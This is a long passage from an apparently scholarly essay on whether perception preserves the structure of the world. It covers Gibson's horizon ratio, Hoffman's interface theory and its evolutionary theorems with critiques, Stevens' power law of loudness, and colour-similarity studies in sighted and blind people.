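The psychologist J. J. Gibson reached the view that perception is direct by a different route, through research on pilots during the Second World War. Sedgwick (2021) explains in *J. J. Gibson's "Ground Theory of Space Perception"* that earlier theorists asked how the eye can tell the distance of a point in empty space. Every point along one line of sight projects to the same place on the retina, so the image seems to contain no information about distance. Gibson replied that people live on the ground. On flat ground, points farther away project to different places on the retina, closer to the image of the horizon. Each direction below the horizon therefore corresponds to exactly one place on the ground, so the image preserves information about distance along this surface.

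Gibson later described light apart from any retina. He called the light that converges on a point from all directions the optic array. The array changes as an observer walks about, but some features, which Gibson called invariants, stay the same. For example, a box that covers two floor tiles at its base covers two tiles wherever the observer stands. In his terms, an invariant specifies a fact about the surroundings when it reliably corresponds to that fact. A perceiver who detects the invariant does not need to build the layout of surfaces from separate sensations.

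Sedgwick identified a powerful example, the horizon ratio, while studying with Gibson. Suppose an eye is at height h above flat ground, and a pole of height v stands at distance d. Let F be the angle from the horizon down to the base of the pole, and E the angle from the horizon up to its top. The line of sight to the horizon runs parallel to the ground and so meets the pole at height h. Therefore

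tan F = h/d and tan E = (v − h)/d.

Adding the two gives v/d, and dividing the sum by tan F gives

(tan E + tan F) / tan F = v/h.

The distance has cancelled out. If the horizon cuts the pole in half, E equals F and the pole is twice as tall as the eye is high, so for an eye 1.6 metres above the ground the pole is 3.2 metres tall. The pole takes up about 18 degrees of the view at 10 metres and less than 2 at 100 metres, but the horizon cuts it in half at both distances. If the observer crouches until the eye is at 0.8 metres, the horizon cuts the pole a quarter of the way up, so its height is four times 0.8, which is again 3.2 metres. The same method works for a pole that doesn't reach the horizon. A pole that rises only halfway to it is half as tall as the eye is high.

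People seem to use this information, at least in part. Rogers (1996), in *The horizon-ratio relation as information for relative size in pictures*, asked 14 graduate students to draw a second pole in a simple picture so that the two would seem equally tall in the scene. When the first pole was entirely below the horizon, the lengths they drew closely followed the horizon ratio. When the horizon crossed the first pole, they drew lines that were too short, mainly where the correct line would have been very long. Bertamini, Yang and Proffitt (1998), in *Relative size perception at a distance is best at eye level*, found that people compared the sizes of objects about 24 and 30 metres away most accurately when the objects were close to eye level.

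Dixon, Wraga and colleagues (2000), in *Eye height scaling of absolute size in immersive and nonimmersive displays*, put standing observers in virtual reality and lowered their simulated eye height to 0.7 of the real one. The observers' judgements of cubes' sizes changed accordingly, and the researchers calculated that the manipulation was 76.8% effective. It had no effect when seated observers saw the cubes on a desktop display. These experiments support Gibson's claim that perceivers use such information, but not his claim that they do so without inference, because a brain that measured the two angles and calculated the height would produce the same judgements.

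The horizon ratio also gives knowledge only of relations. It gives the height of the pole as a multiple of eye height, so an observer who does not know the eye height, as when looking at a photograph, can learn only how tall things are relative to one another. If every length in the scene doubled, including the observer's eye height, all the angles would remain the same. Sedgwick describes similar scales based on the distance between the two eyes and on how far the head moves, and these too compare the scene with the observer's body. None of these measures indicates what the pole is made of, let alone what it is in itself. The ratio also gives the wrong height if the pole stands on a hidden mound, because its base then appears closer to the horizon than it would on level ground.

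Gibson's approach offers an answer to the argument from the nerves. Müller's law concerns the quality of sensations, but Gibson held that perceivers rarely notice their sensations and instead detect structure in the light. The ratio of two angles is the same whatever kind of sensation the optic nerve produces. Gibson's followers, who call themselves ecological psychologists, can treat hallucination much as disjunctivists do, since a person who hallucinates a pole is not detecting anything about one. These answers support the claim that we can perceive relations such as relative height, but they don't show that experience reveals the intrinsic nature of things.

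### The ecological reply to the interface theory

Hoffman and his colleagues argue that natural selection would favour perceptual systems tuned to usefulness over systems that preserve the structure of the world, and they direct this argument at Gibson's theory too. Ecological psychologists reply that the argument is a problem only for representational psychology. They say Hoffman's interface theory is a clear mathematical version of the mainstream view that the brain infers an inner representation from limited data. If perceivers instead detect information that is already in the light, there is no such representation for selection to distort.

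A difference in kind is probably not enough to escape questions about structure and selection. An organism that detects the horizon ratio must respond differently to different ratios. We can describe those responses as a mapping from states of the world to states of the organism, whether or not we call the organism's states representations, and then ask whether the mapping preserves structure and whether selection would favour it. The question about selection remains open because the laws of optics ensure that the ratio is in the light, but not that any animal evolves to use it.

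A better ecological reply appeals to what animals need to do. Gibson thought that animals perceive affordances, the opportunities for action that things offer them, such as climbing a ledge that is low enough. An animal that responds to a ledge's height relative to its own body is responding to something both useful and real, so usefulness and accuracy need not conflict. How often they coincide depends on the animal and the task, and is an empirical question. Where they do, the animal's knowledge is still of a relation between the ledge and its own body.

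## The view that perception is an interface shaped by usefulness

Hoffman argues that natural selection favors the percepts that most help an organism to reproduce, and that these will almost never preserve the structure of the world. Many scientists instead expect selection to have made perception accurate. An animal that misjudges the position of a cliff edge may not live to reproduce, so the animals alive today should descend from ancestors that perceived such things accurately.

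Hoffman compares perception to the desktop on a computer screen. Someone can delete a file by dragging its icon to a picture of a bin without knowing anything about the computer's circuits, and the desktop is useful partly because it hides them. According to Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues, space and time are our desktop and physical objects are icons on it. On this view, a lemon is a data structure that a person creates when they look and discards when they look away. Something still exists when nobody looks, but it need not be yellow or round, or even have a location in space.

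Helmholtz held that a sign need not resemble its object. The interface theory goes further and denies that perception preserves even the relations among its causes. The desktop illustrates this claim imperfectly. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that two files in the same folder may lie far apart on the disk. The desktop therefore loses spatial relations among files. But different icons still stand for different files, and a folder that appears inside another also belongs to it in the computer's directory.

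Prakash and colleagues also mention people with synaesthesia, in whom one sense triggers experiences that normally belong to another. Michael Watson felt shapes in his hands when he tasted food, and mint felt like smooth, cool columns of glass. Mint contains no such columns, and Prakash and colleagues think that the ordinary objects we see resemble their causes no better. The structure-only view can accommodate these cases too. Carol Steen sees moving coloured objects when she hears sounds, and she sees the same object whenever she hears the same sound, as Helmholtz required of a sign. Hoffman and his colleagues rely on mathematical arguments about evolution to show that perception loses structure as well as resemblance.

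### Why fitness beats truth

Those arguments use payoff functions, which assign a fitness value to each state of the world for a given organism, condition and action. Eucalyptus leaves feed a hungry koala but would poison a hungry person, and neither benefits from them when looking for a mate. The leaves are the same in every case, so their payoff does not depend on the leaves alone.

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues compare two strategies for choosing among territories or foods. Each option puts the organism into some sensory state x. Both strategies use the same senses and the same background knowledge, which consists of how common each world state w is, how likely w is to produce x, and what payoff f(w) it brings. From the first two, both can calculate by Bayes' rule how probable each world state is once the organism is in state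 x:

P(w | x) = P(x | w) P(w) / P(x).

The strategies differ in what they do with these probabilities. For each sensory state, "Truth" picks out the single most probable world state and looks up its payoff. It then chooses the option for which this payoff is highest. "Fitness-only" does not settle on any one world state. It averages the payoffs of all the possible ones, weighted by their probabilities,

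F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w | x),

and chooses the option with the highest average.

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues give an example with three foods and two sensory signals:

| Food | Chance of signal 1 | Chance of signal 2 | Share of all food | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/7 | 20 |
| B | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/7 | 4 |
| C | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/7 | 3 |

Given signal 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. Given signal 2, they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. Truth uses only the most likely food for each signal, which is B for signal 1, with a payoff of 4, and C for signal 2, with a payoff of 3, so it chooses signal 1. Fitness-only uses the average payoff, which is (20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5 for signal 1 and (20 + 4 + 9)/5 = 6.6 for signal 2, so it chooses signal 2. Truth does worse here because it leaves out the smaller chance that signal 2 comes from food A, which has a payoff of 20.

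Fitness-only can never have a lower expected payoff on a single free choice, because it chooses the option with the highest expected payoff by definition. The theorem places this fact in an evolutionary game in which organisms take turns to claim territories. One strategy dominates the other if it earns at least as much against either kind of opponent, and more against at least one. In a very large population, the dominant strategy eventually takes over. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues conclude that, over all possible payoff functions and all possible frequencies of world states, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least

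(n − 3)/(n − 1),

where n is the number of sensory states. This comes to 78% for ten sensory states and 98% for a hundred.

The proof of that bound in the paper's preprint contains a doubtful step. Fitness-only is sure to dominate when the two strategies prefer different territories, so the proof estimates how often they prefer the same one. It divides the n ways of agreeing by the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of territories, which gives 2/(n − 1). But those are pairs of different territories, so they exclude the cases of agreement. With two sensory states, the formula gives an impossible probability of 2. If the two preferences were independent and every territory equally likely, the chance of agreement would be 1/n, and the bound would be weaker than necessary.

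The preferences are not independent, however, because both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities. If similar world states have similar payoffs and each sensory state covers only a narrow range of them, the payoff of the most probable world state will be close to the average payoff, and the two strategies will usually agree. If every world state produces its own sensory state, they always agree, and neither dominates. Sharper senses can therefore make the strategies more similar, whereas in the theorem they diverge as n grows. The theorem's result depends on allowing almost any payoff function, including functions with no pattern.

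Even a flawless bound would leave the main question open, because the theorem compares two ways of making a choice rather than two kinds of perceptual mapping. Both strategies receive the same sensory states through the same mapping, which may preserve the order of the world's resources perfectly. Fitness-only also requires the probability of every world state, so it uses more information about the world than Truth does. It is the standard statistical recommendation to keep all the probabilities and maximise expected value.

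Hoffman's group acknowledges part of this. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues explain that they gave both strategies a common framework so that the two could compete, and that they reject the idea of perception as inference to states of an objective world. According to the abstract of the published version of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), if perception did involve such inference, a strategy that did not try to estimate the true state would do consistently better. The result is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that evolution rewards guessing the likeliest state of the world for its own sake, but it does not show that evolved percepts fail to preserve structure.

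### Counting payoff functions

In their 2020 theorems, Prakash and colleagues examine how many payoff functions are homomorphisms, meaning that they carry a structure of the world over to the payoffs. They argue that if very few do, selection will almost never favour percepts that preserve that structure.

The simplest case is a total order, such as amounts of a resource from least to most. Suppose the world has n states in such an order and there are m possible payoffs. Each state can have any of the m payoffs, which makes mⁿ functions in all. Prakash and colleagues leave out the (m − 1)ⁿ functions that never reach the highest payoff, since no strategy could ever earn the maximum under them. That leaves

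mⁿ − (m − 1)ⁿ

admissible functions.

Some of these never fall as the resource increases. Such a function must give the highest payoff to the last state. The payoffs of the other n − 1 states form a sequence that never falls, and we can specify the sequence completely by stating how many times each of the m payoffs occurs in it. There are C(n + m − 2, m − 1) ways to do this, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. By the same reasoning, equally many functions never rise. These reverse the order but don't scramble it, so they count as well. One function belongs to both groups, the one that gives every state the highest payoff, and the total is therefore

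2·C(n + m − 2, m − 1) − 1.

The share of functions that keep the order shrinks quickly:

| States and payoffs (n = m) | Functions that keep the order | Admissible functions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 19 | 58% |
| 5 | 139 | 2,101 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 97,239 | 6,513,215,599 | 0.0015% |

With ten states and ten payoffs, only about 1.5 in 100,000 admissible functions keep the order. With n of each, the number that keep it grows roughly like 4ⁿ, while the number of admissible functions grows roughly like nⁿ, so the share that keep the order approaches zero as n grows.

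Prakash and colleagues prove similar results for three other structures: rearrangements, which underlie symmetry; cycles, such as the hours on a clock face; and the grouping of states into events that can have probabilities. The last theorem excludes the case in which every set of world states counts as an event, because every payoff function then preserves the structure.

The theorem about cycles shows how odd it can be to look for the world's structure in payoffs. A function from n clock positions to m payoffs preserves the cycle if adding positions corresponds to adding payoffs, with both wrapping round at the end. The number of such functions is the greatest common divisor of n and m, so with ten positions and ten payoffs, only ten of 6.5 billion functions preserve the cycle. But fitness does not wrap round, since an animal that gains one more offspring than the maximum does not go back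 to having none. It is therefore no surprise that payoffs lack a cyclic structure, and this is no reason to think that a bird's sense of direction lacks one.

All four theorems turn a count into a probability by treating every admissible payoff function as equally likely. Prakash and colleagues defend this as the standard unbiased choice for a finite set. They say that anyone who prefers different weights must explain why the logic of natural selection requires them, and they believe nobody can.

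Berke and colleagues point out that if all payoff functions are equally likely, the payoff of one state gives almost no information about the payoff of its neighbour. Ten berries might be worth a great deal, eleven nothing, and twelve a great deal again. Perceiving the number of berries approximately would then be useless, and they would expect selection to favour no perceptual strategy over any other. They argue that an organism has reason to perceive a physical dimension only if states close together on it tend to have similar payoffs. Treating all functions as equally likely is therefore hardly neutral, since in most of the resulting worlds a sense organ that groups similar amounts together would not be worth having.

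This objection weakens the claim that preserved order has a probability near zero, but it does not show that payoffs follow the order of the world. Many smooth payoff functions rise and then fall. Prakash and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which sustains human life only when it makes up between about 19.5% and 23.5% of the air. They also mention blood glucose and ultraviolet radiation. Organisms have to keep many quantities within narrow limits, so payoffs that peak in the middle are probably common.

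Another objection is that a payoff function could come close to preserving a structure without doing so exactly. Prakash and colleagues reply that such a function would also come close to countless structures that the world does not have, so selection would have no reason to prefer the real one. For orders, this reply is weak. Ten amounts form 45 pairs. If a creature's percepts rank one pair wrongly and the other 44 correctly, there are indeed other rankings that also differ from its own in a single pair. But each of those can differ from the true ranking in at most two pairs. Every order close to the creature's own is therefore close to the true one as well. (The reply works better for a payoff like that of oxygen, which doesn't come close to preserving the order in the first place.)

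### From payoffs to percepts

The theorems concern payoffs, so Hoffman and his colleagues need a further argument to reach a conclusion about percepts. They return to the imaginary creature that sees only two shades of grey, and suppose that medium amounts of its food are best for it. If it sees one shade for smaller amounts and the other for larger ones, it cannot pick out the medium amounts. A creature that sees light grey only for medium amounts can feed wherever it sees light grey. Selection would favour that creature, even though its shades do not preserve the order of the amounts.

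That result depends on the creature seeing only two shades. If it could see a third, dark grey could mean "little", mid-grey "medium" and light grey "a lot". The shades would then preserve the order of the amounts, and the creature could find the best food just as reliably by feeding where it sees mid-grey. A payoff function that doesn't preserve an order therefore doesn't force percepts to lose that order, because an organism can perceive the amount first and then evaluate it.

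The third shade might require extra resources. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues mention the extra energy that an organism would need to keep track of the truth. Berke and colleagues suspect that tracking the truth may instead take fewer resources, since a system with a single threshold, above which everything looks green, seems simpler to build than one that must switch to green at one point and back to red at another. Neither suggestion settles which system would need more resources in real nervous systems.

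Animals that can correct their own condition have a further reason to preserve the order of amounts in what they perceive. Berke and colleagues report that Anderson faulted the interface theory for ignoring how individuals adapt within their lifetimes. Too little salt and too much are both harmful, for example, so a percept that followed only the payoff would be the same in both cases. The animal could sense that something was wrong, but not whether to look for salt or for fresh water. If its percept followed the amount of salt, it would know which to look for. The payoffs that Hoffman's group cites against accurate perception can therefore make an ordered percept more useful, provided that the animal can act on it.

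A defender of the interface theory could answer that the payoff depends on the animal's condition. More salt is better for an animal that is short of it and worse for one that has too much, so each condition has its own payoff function. This fits how Prakash and colleagues define payoffs, but it means the same perceptual system has to work for at least two payoff functions, one that rises with the amount of salt and one that falls.

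Philosophers have objected instead to the use of "veridical". Hoffman, Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash set out the theory in 2015, and ten groups of commentators responded. *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* (Cohen, 2015), one of these responses, argued that both the case against veridical perception and the case for the interface rest on significant misunderstandings. The objection is usually the one made earlier about the creature's shades of grey, that nobody can call a percept false without first knowing its content.

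The first of Prakash and colleagues' two replies is that the objection relies on percepts representing something, which their theorems don't assume. But if percepts represent nothing, they are neither true nor false, and "not veridical" can only mean that they don't preserve structure. The theorems would then give no reason to doubt the ordinary belief that we usually see things correctly.

Their second reply is that an error-correcting code can detect that a received message differs from the one sent, without anyone knowing what the message says. For example, a sender can add a digit to each block of a message so that the number of ones is always even. If a block arrives with an odd number of ones, it was changed on the way. But codes of this kind test whether a pattern has been preserved, which again is a matter of structure and not of truth, because a false message can be copied faithfully.

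In *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, Edelman (2014) accepts that perception is an interface and that percepts need not resemble objects. He holds that percepts can still be truthful about relations, and he expects evolution to favour this kind of truthfulness. His position combines Hoffman's starting point with something like Helmholtz's conclusion. It suggests that a person can accept the desktop comparison without denying that perception preserves structure.

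Another commentator, Pizlo (2015), claims in *Philosophizing cannot substitute for experimentation* that three-dimensional shape perception is an exception to the theory. Many different solid shapes can project the same flat image onto the retina, but a visual system that assumes symmetry can rule most of them out. According to Pizlo, it then always recovers the true shape. His test presupposes that there are solid objects whose shapes researchers can measure and compare with what people see. Hoffman and his colleagues do not accept this, because they regard physical measurements as another kind of percept. In *Probing the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) replied to the commentators and maintained that selection favours nonveridical perceptions tuned to fitness.

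### One set of percepts for many goals

Before the theorems, the main support for the theory came from computer simulations of evolution. These gave each artificial organism a random way of seeing resources and let it forage. The organisms that collected the highest payoffs had the most offspring, which inherited their way of seeing with occasional mutations. Percepts tuned to payoffs consistently drove out percepts that preserved the order of the resources, but the organisms faced only one payoff function.

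Berke and colleagues find this unrealistic. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. If the frog has no other needs, its percepts may as well merge pools that are too salty with pools that aren't salty enough. But if the larvae it eats live mainly in fresh water, it also needs to tell fresh pools from very salty ones. People have far more goals than this frog, and can use the same branch as firewood, a walking stick, a fishing pole or a splint.

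In 2012, Hoffman and Singh considered whether perception might be shaped by several payoff functions rather than one. They saw no principled reason why adding payoff functions should make perception veridical, but left the question open pending detailed models. Berke and colleagues built such models, keeping as close as they could to the earlier simulations.

Their world contained 11 resources, ordered from 1 to 11. Each organism saw every resource as either red or green, so a perceptual strategy was a list of 11 colours. A strategy that showed 1 to 6 as red and 7 to 11 as green preserved the order, but one that showed 1 to 3 and 9 to 11 as red and 4 to 8 as green did not. Only about 1% of the 2,048 possible strategies preserve the order, so the random starting populations contained very few of them, and mutation was far more likely to destroy the order than to create it.

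Each simulation began with 1,000 organisms. In every generation, each organism made 100 choices, each time from between two and 11 different resources. The organism knew which payoff function currently applied, worked out whether red or green resources were worth more on average under that function, and took a resource of the better colour. Its goal could therefore affect its choice but not how it perceived the resources. After the 100 choices, organisms reproduced in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the 11 colours in an offspring's strategy had one chance in 1,000 of switching.

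The payoff functions were smooth curves with randomly chosen peaks. Berke and colleagues discarded those that only rose or only fell, because percepts tuned to such payoffs preserve the order anyway. They tried nine different numbers of payoff functions, from one to 2,000, and for each number ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations.

With a single payoff function, the most common strategy at the end preserved the order in only 8% of the simulations. This largely reproduced the earlier results. The 8% were partly accidental, since they tended to arise when the best resources happened to lie near one end. The figure rose to 12% with five payoff functions, to more than half with 200, and to 97% with 2,000. With 2,000 functions, 82% of all the organisms divided the resources as evenly as possible, five in one colour and six in the other. Another 11% had the same strategy except for one colour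 at the end of the list.

In a second set of simulations, Berke and colleagues found that two goals, rather than two hundred, are enough to favor order-preserving strategies if the goals differ sufficiently. They used pairs of payoff functions and varied how much the two curves overlapped, running 100 simulations of 500 generations for each degree of overlap. When the curves were almost identical, strategies that broke the order won in 90% of the simulations. Order-preserving strategies won in 91% when the curves overlapped by about half, and in all of them when the curves overlapped by about a tenth.

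Part of the explanation is that a single set of percepts has to distinguish two states whenever the difference between them matters for some goal, so more goals require more distinctions. But distinctions alone don't produce an order. A creature with 11 colours could assign them to the 11 resources at random and still tell every resource from every other. The order emerged because the organisms had only two colours and neighbouring resources had similar payoffs. It was therefore best to give neighbours the same colour, and with a new goal at every turn, a simple division into a lower and an upper half worked well. The winning percepts were therefore veridical in the sense of the debate, but an organism could tell from them only which half of the range a resource belonged to.

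The result also rests on assumptions about the world and perception. Berke and colleagues built an ordered world, as the earlier simulations had, and they limit their conclusion to cases where payoffs are related to that order. A supporter of the interface theory can accept the simulation results and still deny that the real world contains space, time or amounts of anything. But they can't then cite the original simulations as evidence against order-preserving perception without accepting the later ones as evidence for it.

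The other assumption is that goals do not alter percepts. If a branch looked one way to someone who wanted firewood and another way to someone who wanted a weapon, each goal could have its own interface, and none would need to preserve any order. Berke and colleagues think human perception doesn't work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. Some experiments seemed to show that a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper, but the effect disappeared when researchers gave participants another explanation for the backpack. Berke and colleagues admit that whether goals and beliefs ever change what people see remains controversial, and they present their conclusion as conditional on the answer.

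They also say that their result would fail if an organism perceived along more dimensions than it has tasks, because each dimension could then specialise in one task and need not preserve any order. A dung beetle that does only one thing with its ball of dung may therefore have something close to the interface that Hoffman describes. For animals with many goals and a limited number of percepts, the simulations favour perception that preserves at least a rough order.

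Berke and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers that considered several goals. In one, Martínez (2019) offered a family of counterexamples to the interface theory and argued that usefulness drives representations towards truth. Berke and colleagues add that their criticism applies to the theorems as well as to the older simulations. Prakash and colleagues begin with an organism whose payoffs vary with its condition and action, but they then fix both and count payoff functions one at a time, so their theorems don't cover a percept that has to serve many functions at once.

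### Whether the theory undermines itself

The interface theory uses evolution to argue that physical objects are icons. But biologists discovered evolution by looking at physical objects, such as fossils, finches and DNA. If perception misleads us about all of these, the theory seems to undermine its own evidence. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* raises a similar objection. It describes the theory as ending in solipsism, the view that a person can know only that their own mind exists, and calls this position unproductive and, in this case, self-contradictory.

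Hoffman's group assumes throughout that an outer world exists and affects us, so "solipsism" is not quite the right word for their view. The charge of self-contradiction is more serious. Prakash and colleagues reply that they need evolution only as an abstract procedure of variation, selection and retention. Some writers have applied the same procedure to languages, art and social institutions, so using it does not require a commitment to organisms or DNA.

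Their answer covers the theorems, which are pure mathematics and would hold whatever the world was like. But a theorem about payoff functions applies to human perception only if something like selection shaped that perception, and the evidence for that comes from fossils and living organisms. The examples that make the argument persuasive raise the same difficulty. When Prakash and colleagues cite the range of oxygen levels that people can survive, they rely on measurements of a gas to argue that our idea of the physical world, including gases, is a useful fiction.

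Defenders of the interface theory could avoid the contradiction by using evolution only as a premise their opponents accept. They would then argue that if perception reveals the world accurately, biology is true, and if biology is true, selection has made perception inaccurate, so perception does not reveal the world accurately. This argument is coherent, because one can derive an absurd result from a premise without believing the premise. But it still needs the step from biology to inaccurate perception, which the simulations with many goals give reason to doubt. It would also establish less than the interface theory claims, because someone who has given up the biology can no longer use it to argue that perception is an interface or that fitness shaped it.

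## Which relations the senses preserve, lose and add

The arguments about evolution concern organisms in general, most of them hypothetical, while psychophysicists study real ones. They measure stimuli with instruments, ask people to judge them, and compare the relations among the measurements with those among the judgments. For example, they test whether the stronger of two sounds also seems louder.

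### Loudness and the order of intensities

In 1860, Gustav Fechner proposed that sensation grows as the logarithm of the stimulus. His law assumes that every just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect, adds the same amount of sensation. A sound 100 decibels above the threshold of hearing should then seem twice as loud as one 50 decibels above it. The psychologist S. S. Stevens wrote in *Calculating the Perceived Level of Light and Sound* that anyone who listened could tell it seemed vastly more than twice as loud.

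Stevens preferred to ask people directly. In magnitude estimation, one of his methods, a listener gives each sound a number that matches how loud it seems. Stevens (1955) reviewed the available evidence and concluded that, for a typical listener, the loudness L of a 1,000 hertz tone depends on its intensity I roughly as

L = kI^0.3,

where k depends on the units. A rise of ten decibels multiplies the intensity by ten, and because 10^0.3 is about 2, it doubles the loudness. Fifty decibels therefore multiply the loudness by about 2⁵, or 32. Intensity is proportional to the square of sound pressure, so the exponent for pressure is 0.6. For a 3,000 hertz tone it is a little higher, 0.67.

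A power law preserves equal ratios but not equal steps. Doubling the pressure multiplies the loudness by the same factor whatever the starting pressure. Stevens claimed the same for brightness, heaviness, duration and other sensations that vary in amount. The exponents differ widely, and RIT's *Stevens' Power Law* lists 0.33 for the brightness of a small target in the dark and 3.5 for electric shock, so doubling the current makes the shock feel about 11 times as strong.

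To check the law, Stevens's colleagues asked people to match sensations of different kinds. Brightness and loudness both seemed to grow as the cube root of energy. If so, someone who adjusts a sound until it seems as loud as a light is bright should raise the sound's energy tenfold whenever the light's energy rises tenfold. Joseph Stevens and Lawrence Marks found this pattern whether people adjusted the sound or the light. In other experiments, people matched loudness to more than twenty kinds of sensation, and the results agreed with an exponent of about two-thirds for sound pressure.

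These matches support the power law less than they seem to. Let A be the energy of the sound and B that of the light. If loudness is proportional to Aᵃ and brightness to Bᵇ, the two match when

a log A = b log B + c,

where c is a constant. But suppose Fechner was right, and loudness grows as a log A and brightness as b log B. Exactly the same equation follows, so matching cannot distinguish a power law from a logarithmic one. The case for the power law then rests on the assumption that people's numbers are proportional to their sensations, which nobody can check by measuring the sensations separately. The order of intensities is on firmer ground, because both laws imply it.

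The power law is also only approximate, and its exponent can vary with what is being judged. Stevens noted that the loudness of white noise departs significantly from a power function, and that even a 1,000 hertz tone departs from it slightly. In *Voice level*, a study of how people judge vocal loudness, speakers' estimates of their own level grew as the 1.1 power of the sound pressure, while listeners' judgements of another speaker grew as the 0.7 power. Doubling the pressure therefore more than doubles the speaker's estimate but raises the listener's by only about 60%.

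The senses preserve even order only within limits. DIN's *Acoustics* (2023), an edition of the international standard on loudness, specifies which combinations of frequency and pressure listeners aged 18 to 25 hear as equally loud. The latest revision of the standard uses a power exponent to relate loudness to intensity (Suzuki, Takeshima and Kurakata, 2024). A deep tone needs a higher pressure than a 3,000 hertz tone to sound equally loud, so if the 3,000 hertz tone is then turned up slightly, it sounds louder than the deep tone even though its pressure is still lower.

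How bright a light looks depends on its colour as well as its luminance, a measure that weights the power at each wavelength by the eye's sensitivity to it. In an experiment Stevens describes, observers adjusted lights of many colours until all looked equally bright. The calculated luminance of the pale colours was then up to twice that of the vivid ones, so a vivid colour can look brighter than a pale one with higher luminance.

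The ear also adds sounds inconsistently. When two equally intense and equally loud tones are played together, the energy is double that of either tone alone. If the tones are far apart in pitch, Stevens reports, their loudnesses add, so the pair is twice as loud as either tone. If they are very close in pitch, the loudness depends on their combined energy instead, and the pair is only about a quarter louder. By contrast, when lights are combined, the cone signals they produce always add.

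### From a line of wavelengths to a circle of hues

Wavelengths form a line. A violet light might have a wavelength of 420 nanometres, a green one 530 and a red one 680. The red light is 150 nanometres from the green and 260 from the violet, yet most people think red looks more like violet than like green.

Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, asked people to rank all pairs of nine hues by similarity. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places each item at a point so that distances between points match the judged differences as closely as possible. For people with normal vision, the hues formed a circle with red next to violet, much as Isaac Newton had arranged them. Red and violet are at opposite ends of the spectrum, so their similarity has no counterpart in the order of wavelengths.

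The hue circle, however, is only partly an invention of the visual system. Most lights are mixtures of wavelengths, and some of these mixtures connect the two ends of the spectrum. If we gradually replace violet light with red, the colour passes through purple to red. No single wavelength matches these purples, but other mixtures, such as the yellow one described earlier, look just like a single wavelength and so add no new hue. The circle therefore depends partly on which differences between lights the cones lose. Our judgements of how far apart the hues are also add a relation, because nothing in the physics of light makes red close to violet.

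In Shepard and Cooper's study, people with colour blindness judged how similar colours were. When they saw the colours, their judgements produced a colour circle that was collapsed along the line from red to green. When they had only the names, their judgements produced the ordinary circle, so they knew some relations among colours that their own vision had lost.

### Similarity without resemblance

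In 1970, Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman named the idea of shared relations "second-order isomorphism". In a first-order isomorphism, an inner state would share its object's properties, so the state for a square would itself be square. A second-order isomorphism requires only that similar objects have similar states, so the state for a square should be more like the state for a rectangle than like the state for the taste of a fruit.

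Let d(a, b) be the difference between two objects, and d\*(f(a), f(b)) the difference between the states they produce. For any objects a, b, c and e, the requirement is that, at least approximately,

d(a, b) < d(c, e) exactly when d\*(f(a), f(b)) < d\*(f(c), f(e)).

Shepard and Chipman tested the idea on the shapes of 15 US states. Participants judged how similar the shapes were, in one condition from printed outlines and in the other from the states' names alone, so that they had to remember or imagine the shapes. The judgements were much the same in both conditions and corresponded to identifiable features of the states' actual shapes.

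The agreement between the two conditions shows that memory preserves the similarities people see. It does not by itself show that perception preserves the similarities among the shapes, since a person who saw every outline in the same distorted way would also remember it that way. The link to features on the map only partly answers this objection. Two shapes can be alike in size and different in outline, so which of two pairs is more similar depends not only on geometry but also on which features someone chooses to count and how much weight they give each one.

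Shepard (1994), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, suggested that the principles of minds may reflect the principles of the universe, provided that we describe objects and their properties in the right abstract space. This condition matters because researchers can make the two sets of principles agree more easily if they choose the space after seeing people's judgements than if they choose it in advance.

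In Shepard's experiments on imagined rotation, people's reaction times suggested that they pass through intermediate orientations when they picture an object turning. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton pointed out, as Shepard recognised, that this result does not show that the inner states are spatially like the object. A row of numbers that a program updates degree by degree would also pass through intermediate states without turning.

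### Colour relations in people born blind

People who have never seen colours can still learn how they are related. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, tested 16 students who had been totally blind since before six months of age, 16 who had lost their sight at an average age of about 15, and 16 with normal vision. Each student ranked the 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity, using printed or braille cards. Marmor told them to count two colours as similar if they blended into each other.

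Scaling produced a circle of hues for all three groups. The circle for those born blind had the same order as the others, except that gold and yellow had swapped places, as had purple and violet. A two-dimensional arrangement accounted for 79% of the variation in the rankings of the sighted, 72% for those who had lost their sight later, and 44% for those born blind. A single line accounted for 55%, 48% and 27%. This suggests that the students born blind had not merely memorised the colours of the rainbow in order from red to violet.

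Ten of the 16 said they had not thought of the rainbow or a colour wheel, but their combined rankings still formed a circle. They recalled learning about colours from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress. Marmor notes that ordinary grammar carries information too. English speakers describe a green as "bluish", but not a yellow, because green lies next to blue and yellow doesn't.

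Individuals varied widely in how well they fit the group's circle. The group's arrangement accounted for more than half of the variation in every sighted student's rankings, but did so for only seven of the 16 students born blind. For one of the 16, it accounted for just 8%. In every group, students with higher verbal intelligence scores tended to fit better, so the task probably measured reasoning as well as knowledge of colour.

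In an earlier experiment by Shepard and Cooper, the judgements of six people blind from birth formed only two clusters, the warm colours and the cool ones. Marmor thought that the small number of participants, or a difference in age, might explain why this result differed from hers. When they published their research in 1992, Shepard and Cooper reported that all their totally blind participants fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision. Marmor's results show that a person can acquire the colour circle without seeing colours, but not that most blind people do.

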